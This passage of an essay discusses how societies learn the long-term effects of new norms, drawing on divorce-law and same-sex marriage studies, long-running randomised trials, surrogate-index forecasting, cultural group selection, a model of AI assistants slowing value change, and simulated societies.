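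A rough calculation shows how much the two effects can differ in size. Suppose that under the old laws 10% of children would have lived with a divorced mother. The NBER summary reports that unilateral divorce made this 14.5% more likely, which adds about 1.5 children in every hundred. If each of them later earned 9% less, average earnings across the hundred would fall by only about 0.13%. Divorce could therefore seriously harm the children who experience it while the law, through the extra divorces it causes, hardly changes the average. Any larger effect of the law would have to come from marriages that continued or from who married whom, and the sibling study can't measure those.

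The evidence that unilateral divorce saved women's lives is fairly good, but the evidence that it harmed the average child is weaker because it depends largely on one approach to census data. The studies don't support a single verdict on the reform, and more data alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a verdict also depends on how to weigh women's lives against children's years of schooling.

### Same-sex marriage after nine years and after twenty

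In May 2004, Massachusetts became the first American state to allow same-sex couples to marry. Its governor, Mitt Romney, told Congress that the change might affect children's development "and thereby future society as a whole" (later quoted by Good Morning America). At the time, 60% of Americans opposed same-sex marriage and 31% supported it (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

Nearly nine years later, on 26 March 2013, the U.S. Supreme Court heard a challenge to Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage that California's voters had added to the state constitution. Justice Samuel Alito said there wasn't much data about the effects of same-sex marriage, because the first country to adopt it, the Netherlands, had done so in about 2000. He asked why the court should make a decision based on an institution "newer than cell phones or the Internet", and suggested leaving the question to voters and elected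 officials. Justice Anthony Kennedy made a similar point, contrasting "five years of information" with at least 2,000 years of history (KERA News, 2013).

Those who called the evidence on same-sex marriage thin in 2013 were right. Children born to the first married same-sex couples in Massachusetts were eight years old at most. Observers could say that the early predictions of disaster had not come true, but they could not yet say how those children would turn out as adults.

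In 2024, the research organisation RAND and researchers from UCLA published a review of the evidence on same-sex marriage. According to Axios' *Study* (2024), they examined nearly 100 studies and found no harm to marriages between men and women. They also did a new analysis based on when each state changed its law, and found that new marriages rose after legalisation by about 10% overall and by 1% to 2% among different-sex couples. They found no consistent evidence that divorce or unmarried cohabitation increased, and no sign that high school seniors thought less of marriage. RAND described the benefits of legal marriage for same-sex couples and their children as "unambiguously positive".

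Rosenfeld and Feldman (2026) add in *What Happened to the Marriage Alternatives?* that same-sex couples overwhelmingly chose marriage when domestic partnership was also available. This is some evidence against the fear that letting them marry would make marriage less distinctive.

The favourable verdict is strong for the outcomes that RAND measured, which were the ones opponents had warned about, but it can't yet cover a lifetime. Researchers also lost their comparison group within the United States on 26 June 2015, when the Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. *A review of the effects of legal access to same-sex marriage* describes how researchers have used the staggered legal changes before that date, along with similar ones abroad. But the first and last US states to allow same-sex marriage did so only about 11 years apart. If it affects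 the wider society in ways that take 30 years to appear, researchers will have to look for those effects by comparing countries, which differ in many other ways.

The norm could still be reversed after the ruling. The Williams Institute (2025), a research centre at UCLA, noted challenges to *Obergefell* from members of the Supreme Court and from a growing number of state legislatures. Some states had not repealed their bans on same-sex marriage, which could take effect again if the court reversed itself.

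### Who pays for waiting

Donald Verrilli, who argued against Proposition 8 for the federal government, gave Alito a reply that applies beyond marriage. "Waiting is not a neutral act," he said, because it "imposes real costs in the here and now". About 37,000 Californian children were living with same-sex parents who could not marry. He added that Virginia had used the same argument in 1967 to defend its ban on interracial marriage, when it told the court that social scientists were still uncertain how biracial children would fare. He also argued that Proposition 8 went further than waiting, because it put a permanent ban in the constitution.

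Chief Justice John Roberts asked Verrilli how the ban could be harming the children of same-sex couples if, as the couples' supporters said, those children were doing fine. Verrilli answered that marriage would give their families more stability. A child can do well and still benefit from having married parents. Roberts's other question was harder. Verrilli was asking only for California and states like it to allow same-sex marriage, because they already gave same-sex couples nearly all the rights of marriage, and he was willing to wait on the rest of the country. But as Justice Stephen Breyer observed, a state that does nothing for gay couples hurts them much more, so if waiting harms people, most of those harmed were in the states where Verrilli was willing to wait.

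The divorce studies allow a rough estimate of the harm a delay can do. Averaged over the 20 years after reform, unilateral divorce reduced female suicide by about 8%, or 4.5 deaths per million women a year. This evidence could only come from states that had already reformed. If the estimate is right, a state with five million women that waited 20 years for it would have had about 450 more female suicides in the meantime.

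Acting early can also harm people, and Gruber's study suggests that some of those harmed were children. Women in violent marriages could describe their situation in 1969, but a child born in 1975 could not report on growing up under the new law until the 1990s. A legislature that listens only to present complaints will tend to neglect these children, but waiting for complete evidence leaves the women in danger.

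For some reforms, this weighing is irrelevant. Abolition needed no trial, because slavery was wrong and Parliament owed the slaves their freedom whatever happened to the sugar industry. Apprenticeship, the most literal case of waiting, kept hundreds of thousands of people in forced labour for four more years because other people were cautious. Supporters of same-sex marriage make a similar claim about equal treatment. If RAND had found that marriages between men and women fell by 1% to 2% instead of rising, few people who think that gay couples have an equal right to marry would have changed their minds. They would have been consistent, because a person's right to marry doesn't normally depend on whether it leads other people to marry less. The data were still useful against opponents who had predicted that marriage would decline.

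When a reform is owed, the case for waiting doesn't justify delaying it, or holding some people back so that researchers can compare them with the rest. The comparison groups in these studies existed because states disagreed, and others learned from the serious harm that some people in those groups suffered. The case for waiting is still a reason to keep measuring long after the first verdict, and to keep the details of a reform open to change. Nobody in 1834 needed more evidence to free the slaves, but better evidence about land and wages might have led to fairer terms.

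The case for caution is stronger where no principle settles the matter. About a third of American states with unilateral divorce required couples to live apart first, for between six months and five years. A woman in danger may be owed a quick way out, but principles of justice don't settle whether an ordinary couple should wait six months or a year. A state loses little by letting others go first on such questions, provided that someone is still tracking the results 20 years later.

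## Randomised trials followed for decades

Officials and researchers have used lotteries to offer some families a housing voucher or some children a preschool place, and in a few cases they have followed both the winners and the losers for decades. These trials can show how long a change in circumstances takes to affect a person's life. They have better comparison groups than studies of state laws, because chance decided who went into each group. But they left the surrounding norms alone, so they can't show whether a new norm is good, and no government has assigned a new norm by lottery.

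### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 poor families with children in the Moving to Opportunity experiment. The families lived in subsidised housing in high-poverty parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery gave some of them a rent voucher that, for the first year, they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, and help finding a home there. Others got an ordinary voucher, and a control group got no voucher.

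In the early results, adults who moved to better neighbourhoods had better mental and physical health, and their families were safer, but neither the adults nor the older children earned more. The official final evaluation, which used data from 2008 and 2009, found no effect on the children's economic outcomes either.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, looked again with tax records up to 2012. Among children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery (eight on average), those whose families won the low-poverty voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48% of these families used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children who moved with it was about twice as large, at $3,477 a year, or 31% of the control group's average earnings. Children aged 13 to 18 at the lottery earned slightly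 less than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. The adults' earnings still showed no effect.

To find out why earlier studies had missed the gain, Chetty and colleagues repeated their analysis with the earlier studies' choices:

| Children included | Earnings measured | Effect of winning the low-poverty voucher, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the lottery | At 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 |
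| All ages | At 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$303, not significant |
| Under 13 at the lottery | At 24 or older, 2008 only | +$1,841, not significant |
| Under 13 at the lottery | At 16 to 21 | −$31, not significant |

Combining all the children hid the gains of the younger ones. In 2008, the researchers would have had only 552 earnings records for the younger group, too few for a reliable estimate. The gain appeared only after people had finished their education and started working, so there was none at ages 16 to 21.

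When a norm changes for everybody at once, the first people to reach adulthood afterwards are those who were oldest when it changed, so it had the fewest years of their childhood to affect them. The first Swedes to reach adulthood after the smacking ban, for example, were already teenagers when it passed. In Moving to Opportunity, the oldest children, unlike the younger ones, seem to have ended up worse off for moving, perhaps because it took them away from their friends. Early evidence about adults may therefore point in the opposite direction from later evidence.

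Researchers who divide a trial into enough subgroups will find an effect by luck, and others had already divided this one by sex, race and city. But Chetty and colleagues had a reason to look at age, because a separate study of more than five million families had found that children gained more from moving to a better area if they moved younger. In a test that allowed for all the subgroups, luck would produce results this strong less than 1% of the time. The trial can't show why younger children gained more. They spent more years in the new neighbourhood, but they may also have found the move easier.

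Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving at about age eight adds $302,000 to a child's lifetime earnings. That figure is a forecast, since the children were still in their twenties.

### Preschool gains that turned into losses

Tennessee's free preschool programme takes four-year-olds from low-income families for a school year. Seventy-nine sites had more applicants than places in 2009 and 2010, and chose among the applicants at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of these children, of whom 1,852 were offered a place and 1,138 went on a waiting list.

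At the end of the preschool year, the programme had clearly improved children's test results, especially in literacy, but most of the advantage was gone by the end of kindergarten. Children who had attended preschool did worse on state tests in third grade, when they were about nine, and were further behind by sixth grade. The estimated effect of attending on maths scores was −0.23 standard deviations in third grade and −0.33 in sixth. A drop of 0.33 standard deviations would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 37th. The estimated effect on reading scores was −0.12 in third grade, which could have been chance, and −0.24 in sixth.

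By sixth grade, schools had also recorded a rule violation for 23.1% of the children with an offer, compared with 18.5% of the others. Of the children with an offer, 11.7% were in special education, compared with 8.4% of the others.

The researchers needed parents' consent for the early tests, so they have those results for only 1,076 children. The early gains and later losses could therefore have come from different children. But the consenting group also had lower scores in sixth grade, although the gap was smaller.

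Nobody has established what went wrong. Durkin and colleagues suggest that preschools concentrate on skills such as knowing the alphabet, which other children soon pick up in kindergarten. This could explain why the advantage faded, but not why the children fell behind. They speculate that the children fell behind because teachers have to control a room of 20 four-year-olds so closely that the children get less practice at controlling themselves. Steven Barnett, a preschool researcher quoted in VoterVoice's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, thinks the fault may lie with how later schools treated the children who had been to preschool. This is still possible even though the two groups went on to schools and teachers of similar quality. Part of the gap in special education may exist because most of the preschool classes were in elementary schools,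 whose staff had an extra year to identify children for it.

Tennessee passed a law on preschool quality in 2016, after the trial's first results came out, according to Vanderbilt University's *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions* (2022). That was a reasonable response to bad results, but it meant that the sixth-grade results, which came out in 2022, described a programme that had already changed. If a government revises a policy every few years, the policy's supporters can always say that the long-term evidence concerns an older version.

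The losses in Tennessee may not be the final result. In Boston, researchers found that preschool had no effect on test scores, but Fortune (2022) reports that children who attended were 6% more likely to finish high school and 8.3% more likely to go straight to college. The researchers attribute these gains to better behaviour. The first group of Tennessee children had all turned 21 by the autumn of 2026. At that age, the children who gained from Moving to Opportunity were not yet earning more than the control group.

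### Perry, fifty years on

The longest follow-up of any randomised preschool programme covers just 123 children. They were black, came from poor families in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and had low IQ scores at age three. In the 1960s, the Perry Preschool Project gave 58 of them two years of preschool, with a two-and-a-half-hour session each weekday and a weekly home visit from a teacher. The other 65 received neither the preschool sessions nor the visits.

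Interviewers reached 102 of the participants again at about age 54. Bennhoff, García and Ermini Leaf (2023), in *The Dynastic Benefits of Early Childhood Education*, report that the preschool group had a high school graduation rate 17 percentage points higher than the control group. The preschool group earned over 50% more on average between ages 20 and 40. At midlife they scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on cognitive skills and half a standard deviation higher on non-cognitive skills. They had spent almost two years less in jail or prison, but that estimate is very imprecise because the sample is so small. The researchers value the benefits to participants at six times the cost.

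By then, the participants' children had also grown up. García, Heckman and Ronda (2021) report in *The Lasting Effects of Early Childhood Education on Promoting the Skills* that those whose parents had attended the preschool were better educated, healthier and more likely to have a job, and that they committed fewer crimes.

Assignment was not fully random. Working mothers found it hard to be at home for the teacher's visits, so the project's staff swapped some of their children out of the preschool group. As a result, about 91% of mothers in that group did not work, compared with 69% in the control group. Bennhoff and colleagues correct for this in several ways and get similar results, but the sample is still small, at 123 children.

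Perry, which supporters of public preschool often cite, was a small, intensive programme, and none of its control group went to another preschool. In Tennessee, about a third of the children who missed out on a place and whose parents gave interviews were in Head Start, the federal preschool programme, or in private childcare. These differences may help reconcile Perry's long-lasting benefits with Tennessee's results. Childhood has also changed by the time researchers have followed children for 50 years.

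Studies of Head Start show the same problem over a shorter period. Durkin and colleagues describe one that compared siblings born between 1976 and 1986. Those who had attended did better as adults, even though their advantage in test scores had faded. When other researchers followed the same people for longer, the benefits shrank, and the effects on children who attended more recently were mostly negative.

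### Predicting late results from early ones

Governments that can't wait 50 years need some way to use early results. Similarly, doctors testing a cancer drug often measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Tumour size is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict a later result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to combine several of these measurements into a single prediction.

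The method needs two sets of data. The first is a set of older records that include both the early measurements and the late outcome, which researchers use to learn how the measurements predict the outcome. The second is data from a new trial in which only the early measurements are available. Researchers use the relationship found in the older records to predict the late outcome for each person in the trial. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

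Suppose a new kind of school raises reading scores at age ten by 5 points but lowers behaviour scores by 1 point. Older records show that, when the other score is the same, an extra point in reading goes with $100 more in yearly earnings at 30, and an extra point for behaviour with $200 more. The estimate is then:

effect on yearly earnings at 30 = (5 × $100) + (−1 × $200) = +$300

The estimate is right only if three assumptions hold. The trial must compare similar groups, which a lottery ensures. The early measurements must capture every route by which the school affects earnings. If the school leaves children with fewer friends, and this later costs them $500 a year, the true effect is a loss of $200. Finally, people with the same early scores must go on to earn similar amounts in the old records and the new trial. If employers now pay only half as much for reading skill, the gain falls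 to $50.

Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising of how a surrogate can fail. People who click on an informative advertisement are often interested in the product, so clicks predict sales. An advertiser who switches to clickbait will get more clicks but no more sales. Similarly, schools that teach to the test raise scores without improving the adult lives that the scores used to predict. Measuring several early outcomes makes such failures less likely, because clickbait doesn't keep people on the website.

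An unrandomised study of HOPE VI, an American programme that rebuilt public housing, gives another example of a misleading early sign. Neighbourhood poverty fell by 10 percentage points because richer people moved in (Georgia Municipal Association, *Neighborhood revitalization can break poverty cycle*). Adults in public housing had no income gains (Opportunity Insights, 2026), but children who grew up in the rebuilt housing earned 16% more at age 30.

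### How well the prediction worked

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a trial with a known long-term result. In the late 1980s, a lottery assigned 4,405 welfare recipients in Riverside, California, to a programme that urged them to take any job they could find, and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

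The researchers set this result aside and tried to predict it from the first 18 months of data. Using records on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they built an index that predicted employment over nine years from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. Applied to Riverside, the index gave an effect of 6.1 points, very close to the actual result. Assuming that the average effect of the first 18 months would last would have given 11.7 points. With only three months of data, however, the index gave 1.1 points.

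The result is impressive, but this was a fairly easy case. The early measurements were of the same kind as the late outcome, and the first 18 months were part of the nine-year average. The older records also came from the same state in the same period. Even so, people with the same early record went on to have slightly different employment rates in Riverside than in the other places. The difference was about one percentage point and statistically significant.

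The estimate's precision also depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers do not assume that the early measurements capture every way the programme affects later outcomes, the Riverside data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues could check their assumptions only because they had the nine-year results. Researchers with only the older records and a new trial's early results have no statistical test that would show whether the assumptions fail.

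Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched known long-term results. Each entry needs a trial that somebody has already followed for years. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* tests the approach on nine trials in development economics, all of which had to be long-running.

New trials will soon need such a library. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Miller and Verma, 2026) sets out a registered plan to follow a more recent housing experiment for up to seven years. The study will measure the parents' earnings and the children's school performance, but the youngest children will still be at school when it ends. Researchers will have to predict those children's adult earnings, and the Boston results suggest that test scores alone would be a poor guide.

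### Why a new norm is harder to predict

An index that uses behaviour at age 10 to predict earnings at 50 has to be based on data about people who were 10 at least forty years ago. It may work well if little has changed since then, but the faster norms change, the less those people's lives resemble the lives today's children will lead.

The kibbutz children's houses show how a correlation found under an old norm can fail to hold under a new one. A forecast based on what insecure attachment predicts in family homes would probably have been too pessimistic about most of the infants who slept in the children's houses.

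A norm also affects everyone at once, whereas a trial changes the lives of a few people in a society that otherwise stays the same. In the school example, part of the $100 for each reading point may come from beating other applicants to a job. If every school adopts the new method, all the applicants read better and that part of the gain disappears, so the norm has changed the relationship that the prediction relied on. Simulation, another shortcut, can represent this kind of competition, but someone has to supply the rules for how people respond.

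An outcome that nobody has thought of measuring is even harder to predict. Prediction requires older records of the late outcome, so someone must have considered it important decades earlier. The founders of the kibbutzim could not have predicted how communal sleeping would affect attachment, because psychologists had not yet developed a way to measure attachment. People may also come to care about different things after living under a norm, as Dewey expected. Researchers can use an index to forecast people's incomes at 50, but not whether those people will still think income was the right thing to measure.

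Surrogates are therefore most useful for variations on familiar norms, such as a longer or shorter waiting period before divorce. For a norm with no close precedent, a prediction from early results is still better than a guess, and researchers can test it along the way. They could use results at age 10 to predict those at 15, and check that prediction before trusting a forecast for age 50. If the prediction for age 15 is badly wrong, people learn 35 years early not to rely on the later forecast, though they can act on the warning only if the norm is still reversible.

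## Mathematical models and simulated societies

Norms can improve even if nobody studies their results. If groups with worse norms break up more often, while groups with better ones grow and split, the better norms will spread. This process, which researchers call cultural group selection, is very slow. Kitcher's history of ethics relies partly on it.

### How long competition between groups takes

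In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated the speed of cultural group selection from how often groups ceased to exist in the New Guinea highlands, using anthropologists' accounts of warfare there before colonial contact. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* describes a typical case, in which a clan loses a war to a neighbour and most of its members scatter to other clans where they have relatives. About 18% of clans among the Mae Enga, one of the peoples in the study, disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across all the peoples with usable figures, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

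Two of the three researchers, Richerson and Boyd (1997), summarised the result in a later draft, *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality*. They put the long-term rate for the whole area at 10% to 20% per generation, and calculated that a rare but favoured institution could become common in about a thousand years at that rate.

A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, gives a similar answer. Suppose that 1% of clans have a helpful practice, that only clans without it ever break up, and that the surviving clans split to fill the empty land. If a share *e* of the clans without the practice disappears each generation, the ratio of clans with it to clans without it grows each generation by a factor of:

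1 / (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 16.7%, the ratio grows by a fifth per generation, and the practice takes about 37 generations, or 930 years, to reach 90% of clans. It takes about 450 years at the highest rate and more than 10,000 at the lowest. These times are underestimates, because real clans also lose wars through bad luck or small numbers.

The estimate also assumes that new groups form when old ones split, and so keep the parent group's customs. If new groups were random mixtures of migrants, the differences between groups would soon vanish. The New Guinea records provide good evidence that groups form by splitting. The estimate further assumes that differences in custom last for generations and affect which groups survive. Richerson and Boyd acknowledge that the highland records contain little evidence of either, though they think data from elsewhere suggest that groups often differ in their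 ability to compete.

Turchin also objects that clans are small, and that warring clans mostly belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely eliminated one another. Competition between clans can therefore test the customs on which neighbouring clans differ, but a norm that an entire people shares might go untested for much longer than a thousand years.

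Norms can spread faster if people copy them. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* separates conquest and population growth from two processes that depend on individual decisions, in which people imitate successful groups or move to them. Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* models imitation mathematically and finds that norms that benefit a group can spread quickly under plausible conditions. The same process can combine good norms that began in different groups.

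People can copy only the success they can see. If a norm makes a group richer within 5 years but harms the adults raised under it after 40, neighbouring groups will probably copy it before the harm appears. Selection by survival is slower, but it also reflects late effects that influence whether the group survives. Imitation may therefore spread norms faster because it uses less of the evidence.

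Some critics doubt that selection explains much cultural change. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports Kim Sterelny's argument that people learn from many members of their community and from their surroundings, so a custom has no clear line of descent on which selection could act. And a norm that survives isn't necessarily good to live under. Turchin cites an estimate that 35% of Mae Enga men died from causes related to war. Competition between clans favours whatever helps a clan win, even though its members might have preferred a norm that ended the fighting.

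### Values that trail a moving optimum

People who notice that a norm no longer suits them can change it without waiting for their group to collapse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, models how closely they can keep up with changing circumstances. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero built the model to study personal AI assistants that learn what their users value and may then keep them from outgrowing those values.

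The model represents a person's values as a point in a space with many dimensions. A second point, the optimum, represents the values that would serve that person best, and it moves as circumstances change. People's values shift through random exploration, the pull of their neighbours' values, learning from experience, and the influence of the assistant. The effects of learning and the assistant are easiest to see in the case of a single user with no exploration or neighbours.

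Let *E* be the optimum, *V* the user's values and *M* the assistant's picture of those values. The learning rate *w* is the share of the gap between *V* and *E* that the user would close in one step without an assistant. The assistant's influence is α, and λ is the rate at which it updates its picture of the user. Then:

change in *V* per step = *w*(*E* − *V*) + α(*M* − *V*)

change in *M* per step = λ(*V* − *M*)

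If the optimum moves steadily at speed *v*, the user and the assistant eventually move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The second equation then gives λ(*V* − *M*) = *v*, so the assistant's picture trails the user by *v*/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives *v* = *w*(*E* − *V*) − α*v*/λ, and therefore:

steady gap between the user and the optimum = *v*(1 + α/λ) / *w*

This matches the result in Tomašev and colleagues' theoretical analysis. They write it as *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*) with a minus sign, because they measure the gap in the opposite direction.

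Their default settings include a learning rate of 0.05, an update rate of 0.1 and a drift of 0.002 per step. In their simulations the optimum wanders at random, whereas the formula assumes that it keeps moving in one direction. With steady movement at that speed, the gaps are:

| Assistant's influence (α) | Steady gap | How many steps out of date the user's values are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 0.04 | 20 |
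| 0.1 (the default) | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 |

An optimum that moved ten times as fast would make every gap ten times as large.

The user may not notice the problem, because the assistant's picture trails the user by only 0.02 in both rows with an assistant. In the model, how often people use the assistant depends on how well it matches their own values. With the default settings, they use it 99.8% of the time when the mismatch is 0.02, however far they and the assistant have both fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

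Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden jump in the optimum. People with a weakly influential assistant (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strongly influential one (α = 0.5) were still badly adapted at the end of the 150-step run. The researchers describe the second group as trapped, but their equations imply that people always catch up after a single jump if the optimum then stays still. With the default learning and update rates, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 32 steps under weak influence and every 89 under strong influence, compared with 14 without an assistant.

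Another version of the model lets people shape the optimum, since institutions partly follow what people value. If people are slow to change, institutions slow down too, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions move towards public opinion at the same rate as people learn, then without assistants the optimum moves at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With the default assistants, it moves at a third of that speed. In this model, assistants therefore slow change, contrary to the worry that AI will make norms change too fast.

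The pull of neighbours can also do harm. If one group's optimum is at +1 and another's at −1, a strong enough pull brings everyone to 0, which suits neither group. Everyone would then live the same way, with no alternative to compare it with, which was Mill's worry about people who all change together.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant could reduce its influence whenever its user falls behind the optimum, and update its picture of the user more quickly. This works well in their simulation, but it requires information about where the optimum is, which the assistant could just give to the user. They accept that a real system would need to rely on indirect signals, which brings back the difficulty of predicting late results from early ones.

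The model also assumes that moving towards the optimum is good. Tomašev and colleagues point out that real societies can drift in harmful directions, for instance towards weaker protection of human rights, and that attachment to old values might then protect people. Nobody in the simulation is born or dies, so the model can't represent how upbringing affects the next generation.

The most important simplification for the argument about speed is that users respond to the current optimum at every step, without having to wait for evidence. The gap exists only because they take time to change their values.

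### What a delay adds

A short calculation, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Tomašev and colleagues, shows what waiting for evidence would do. Leave out the assistant, and suppose that people correct only the gap that existed τ years ago. Each year, the movement of the optimum adds *v* to the gap, and people's corrections reduce it:

change in the gap per year = *v* − *w* × (the gap τ years ago)

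If the gap settles down, it settles at *v*/*w*, with or without a delay. But a delay limits how far people can reduce the gap. Without one, they can make it as small as they like by learning faster, which means raising *w*. With one, they overshoot if they respond too strongly, because they go on correcting the gap for years after they have closed it. People make the same mistake with a shower that takes a minute to respond, when they keep turning the tap towards hot because the water is still cold.

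For an equation of this kind, the swings die away only if *w* times τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly π/2, the gap swings back and forth forever, and each full swing takes four times as long as the delay. Above π/2, every swing is bigger than the last. The learning rate must therefore stay below π/(2τ), which puts a floor under the steady gap:

steady gap = *v*/*w* > 2*v*τ/π

Suppose the important consequences of a norm take 30 years to appear, and the optimum moves one unit a year. Each year, people can then safely correct at most about 5% of the gap they see between the norm and the optimum, and the steady gap can't fall below 19 units. If the optimum moves ten units a year, the minimum is 191 units.

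In both cases people at the floor live by norms that would have suited the world about 19 years earlier. These norms may still work reasonably well when change is slow, but when change is ten times as fast, those 19 years contain as much change as 190 years did before. Trying harder to learn from the same late evidence only makes the swings worse. To keep the floor where it was, people would need the evidence after 3 years instead of 30.

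The floor is optimistic in one respect, because a society close to it would swing for a very long time before settling. To avoid overshooting altogether, people would have to learn more cautiously, and the steady gap would then be at least 82 units at the slower speed of change. Exactly how people use the old evidence matters little. If they could see where the optimum was 30 years ago and move straight there, they would always be 30 years behind, and the gap would still be ten times as large when change was ten times as fast.

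If the optimum moved in a straight line at a constant speed, people could work out its speed from old observations and aim ahead of it, which could close the gap. The floor therefore applies to changes people can't foresee. It also matters less for norms whose main effects appear early, such as a rule against a harm that victims can already describe. A real norm has many consequences with different delays, so no single value of τ describes them all.

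The illustration supports only the claim that when evidence arrives late and people can't forecast well, faster change leaves them further behind the best norms, even if they respond to the evidence as well as they can. It doesn't show how fast the best norms are actually changing or whether AI will make them change faster. It also leaves out entrenchment, since people in it can always reverse what they have done.

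### Simulated societies as a substitute for waiting

A simulated society might supply the missing evidence, since a computer can simulate a century in minutes. Researchers usually build such societies as agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals follow rules and affect one another.

*Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024) describes an agent-based model built on Dewey's idea that values are tools for dealing with moral problems. The simulated societies use technologies to meet their needs, and the technologies have side effects that nobody recognises as moral problems at first. In one example, a society burns coal and has no environmental values. People see the pollution as a moral problem only when it becomes undeniable. A value such as sustainability may then emerge, and if it does, the society prefers wind power once it is available. Feedback can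 therefore be delayed even after the evidence has arrived, because people may not recognise it.

De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model many times to find out whether it could reproduce four patterns that other scholars had described, and under what conditions:

- societies have values that stay fairly stable
- some societies are more open to change than others
- moral revolutions sometimes change values radically in a short time
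- societies can get locked into a technology that they find morally unacceptable

The model reproduced all four, which shows that Dewey's account is coherent enough to turn into a working program and can generate familiar kinds of history. But a model built on a different theory might generate them too, and de Wildt and van de Poel say they have not tested whether theirs fits real societies. The model measures time in "ticks", which don't correspond to years. A moral revolution counts as fast if it takes up a small part of the run, so the model can't be used to estimate whether learning from a norm takes 10 years or 100. It also doesn't distinguish particular values, such as privacy or sustainability, so it can't be used to evaluate a particular norm.

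Diallo, Shults and Wildman (2020) argue in *Minding morality* that policymakers should test policies in artificial societies before adopting them, because a policy can have disastrous side effects. They describe a dengue vaccine that protected children who had already had the disease but could make a later infection more dangerous for those who had not. A small number of children in the Philippines died. Opponents of vaccination still cite the case, and Diallo and colleagues say it has contributed to millions of parents refusing other vaccines for their children.

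Diallo and colleagues argue that a simulation without norms can mislead. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many models estimated how far restrictions would reduce infections but left out the values and social ties that influenced whether people obeyed them. Diallo and colleagues simulated a Western city with a majority and a minority group. Its residents marry, have children, grow old and meet one another every week. They ran the simulation without norms about who may mix with whom, with the norms of an open society, and with more conservative norms that restricted contact between some groups. They report statistically significant differences between runs with and without norms. These differences show that the assumptions about norms matter, but not which version is closest to a real city. Diallo and colleagues say that validating the outcomes was not their aim.

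Diallo and colleagues recommend that researchers use such a model in four steps: build an artificial society that includes norms, check that it behaves like the real one, introduce the policy, and check whether the resulting changes match those in real societies with that policy. If nobody has lived under a norm, researchers have to wait until people have tried it before they can take the last step. The simulation can still suggest what to look for.

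### Survey answers and decades nobody has lived

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, allow richer simulations. Researchers can describe a person to the model and ask how that person would respond, instead of writing rules for each simulated person. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this as a next step after their equations. Researchers could put populations of language-model agents with different cultural backgrounds through a sudden change in social conditions and see whether the agents kept their old values. The simulated people could argue, misunderstand one another and invent excuses, none of which the equations allow.

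Researchers can test such agents by comparing their answers with those of real people. Tomašev and colleagues review comparisons showing that language models don't automatically represent a population well. Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of several language models. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human ratings shifted towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less well. The mismatch persisted even when they steered the models towards particular demographic groups. A simulated society with too little disagreement would be a poor test of a norm, because it could leave out the people the norm suits badly.

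Better models may well remove these faults. But even if one eventually predicted everyone's survey answers perfectly, that would show only that it could predict how people respond to questions about the world they know. A perfect simulation of Swedish opinion in 1979 would have shown what parents expected the smacking ban to do, but not how children born that year would later treat their own children.

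A language model also learns from what people have written, including their mistakes. One trained on everything published by 1930 would have learned the psychological theories that led the kibbutz founders to favour communal sleeping. If it had simulated children raised this way and they had turned out well, the result might have partly reflected the expectations of experts at the time.

Forecasts of social change also differ from survey predictions because their errors build up. If a model gets one person's survey answer wrong, the mistake doesn't affect its prediction for the next person. In a simulation of 40 years, a small mistake about how parents respond to a new norm changes the children, who later become parents themselves. Researchers could run the simulation thousands of times to see how much the results vary, but agreement between runs would be little evidence of accuracy if they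 all contained the same mistake.

A fairer test of whether simulations can forecast the effects of norms would be to train a model only on text from before a reform, ask it to forecast the reform's effects decades later, and compare the forecast with what happened. The American divorce laws would be a good case, because the early rise in divorces gave little hint of the later fall in women's suicides. The cut-off date would have to be strict, because a model trained on the later studies could repeat their findings. Success on many such reforms would be a reason to trust forecasts about similar norms, and would in effect shorten the delay in the calculation above. It would be weaker evidence about norms for a world that differs greatly from any in the training data.

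An accurate forecast of what people will do doesn't settle whether they should welcome it. Simulated citizens who approve of their upbringing are no better judges of it than real people who were raised to approve of theirs, and the simulated citizens' approval may also reflect how the model was trained. Tomašev and colleagues themselves write that simulations should inform real-world studies but can't replace them.

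## What studies of AI use have measured so far

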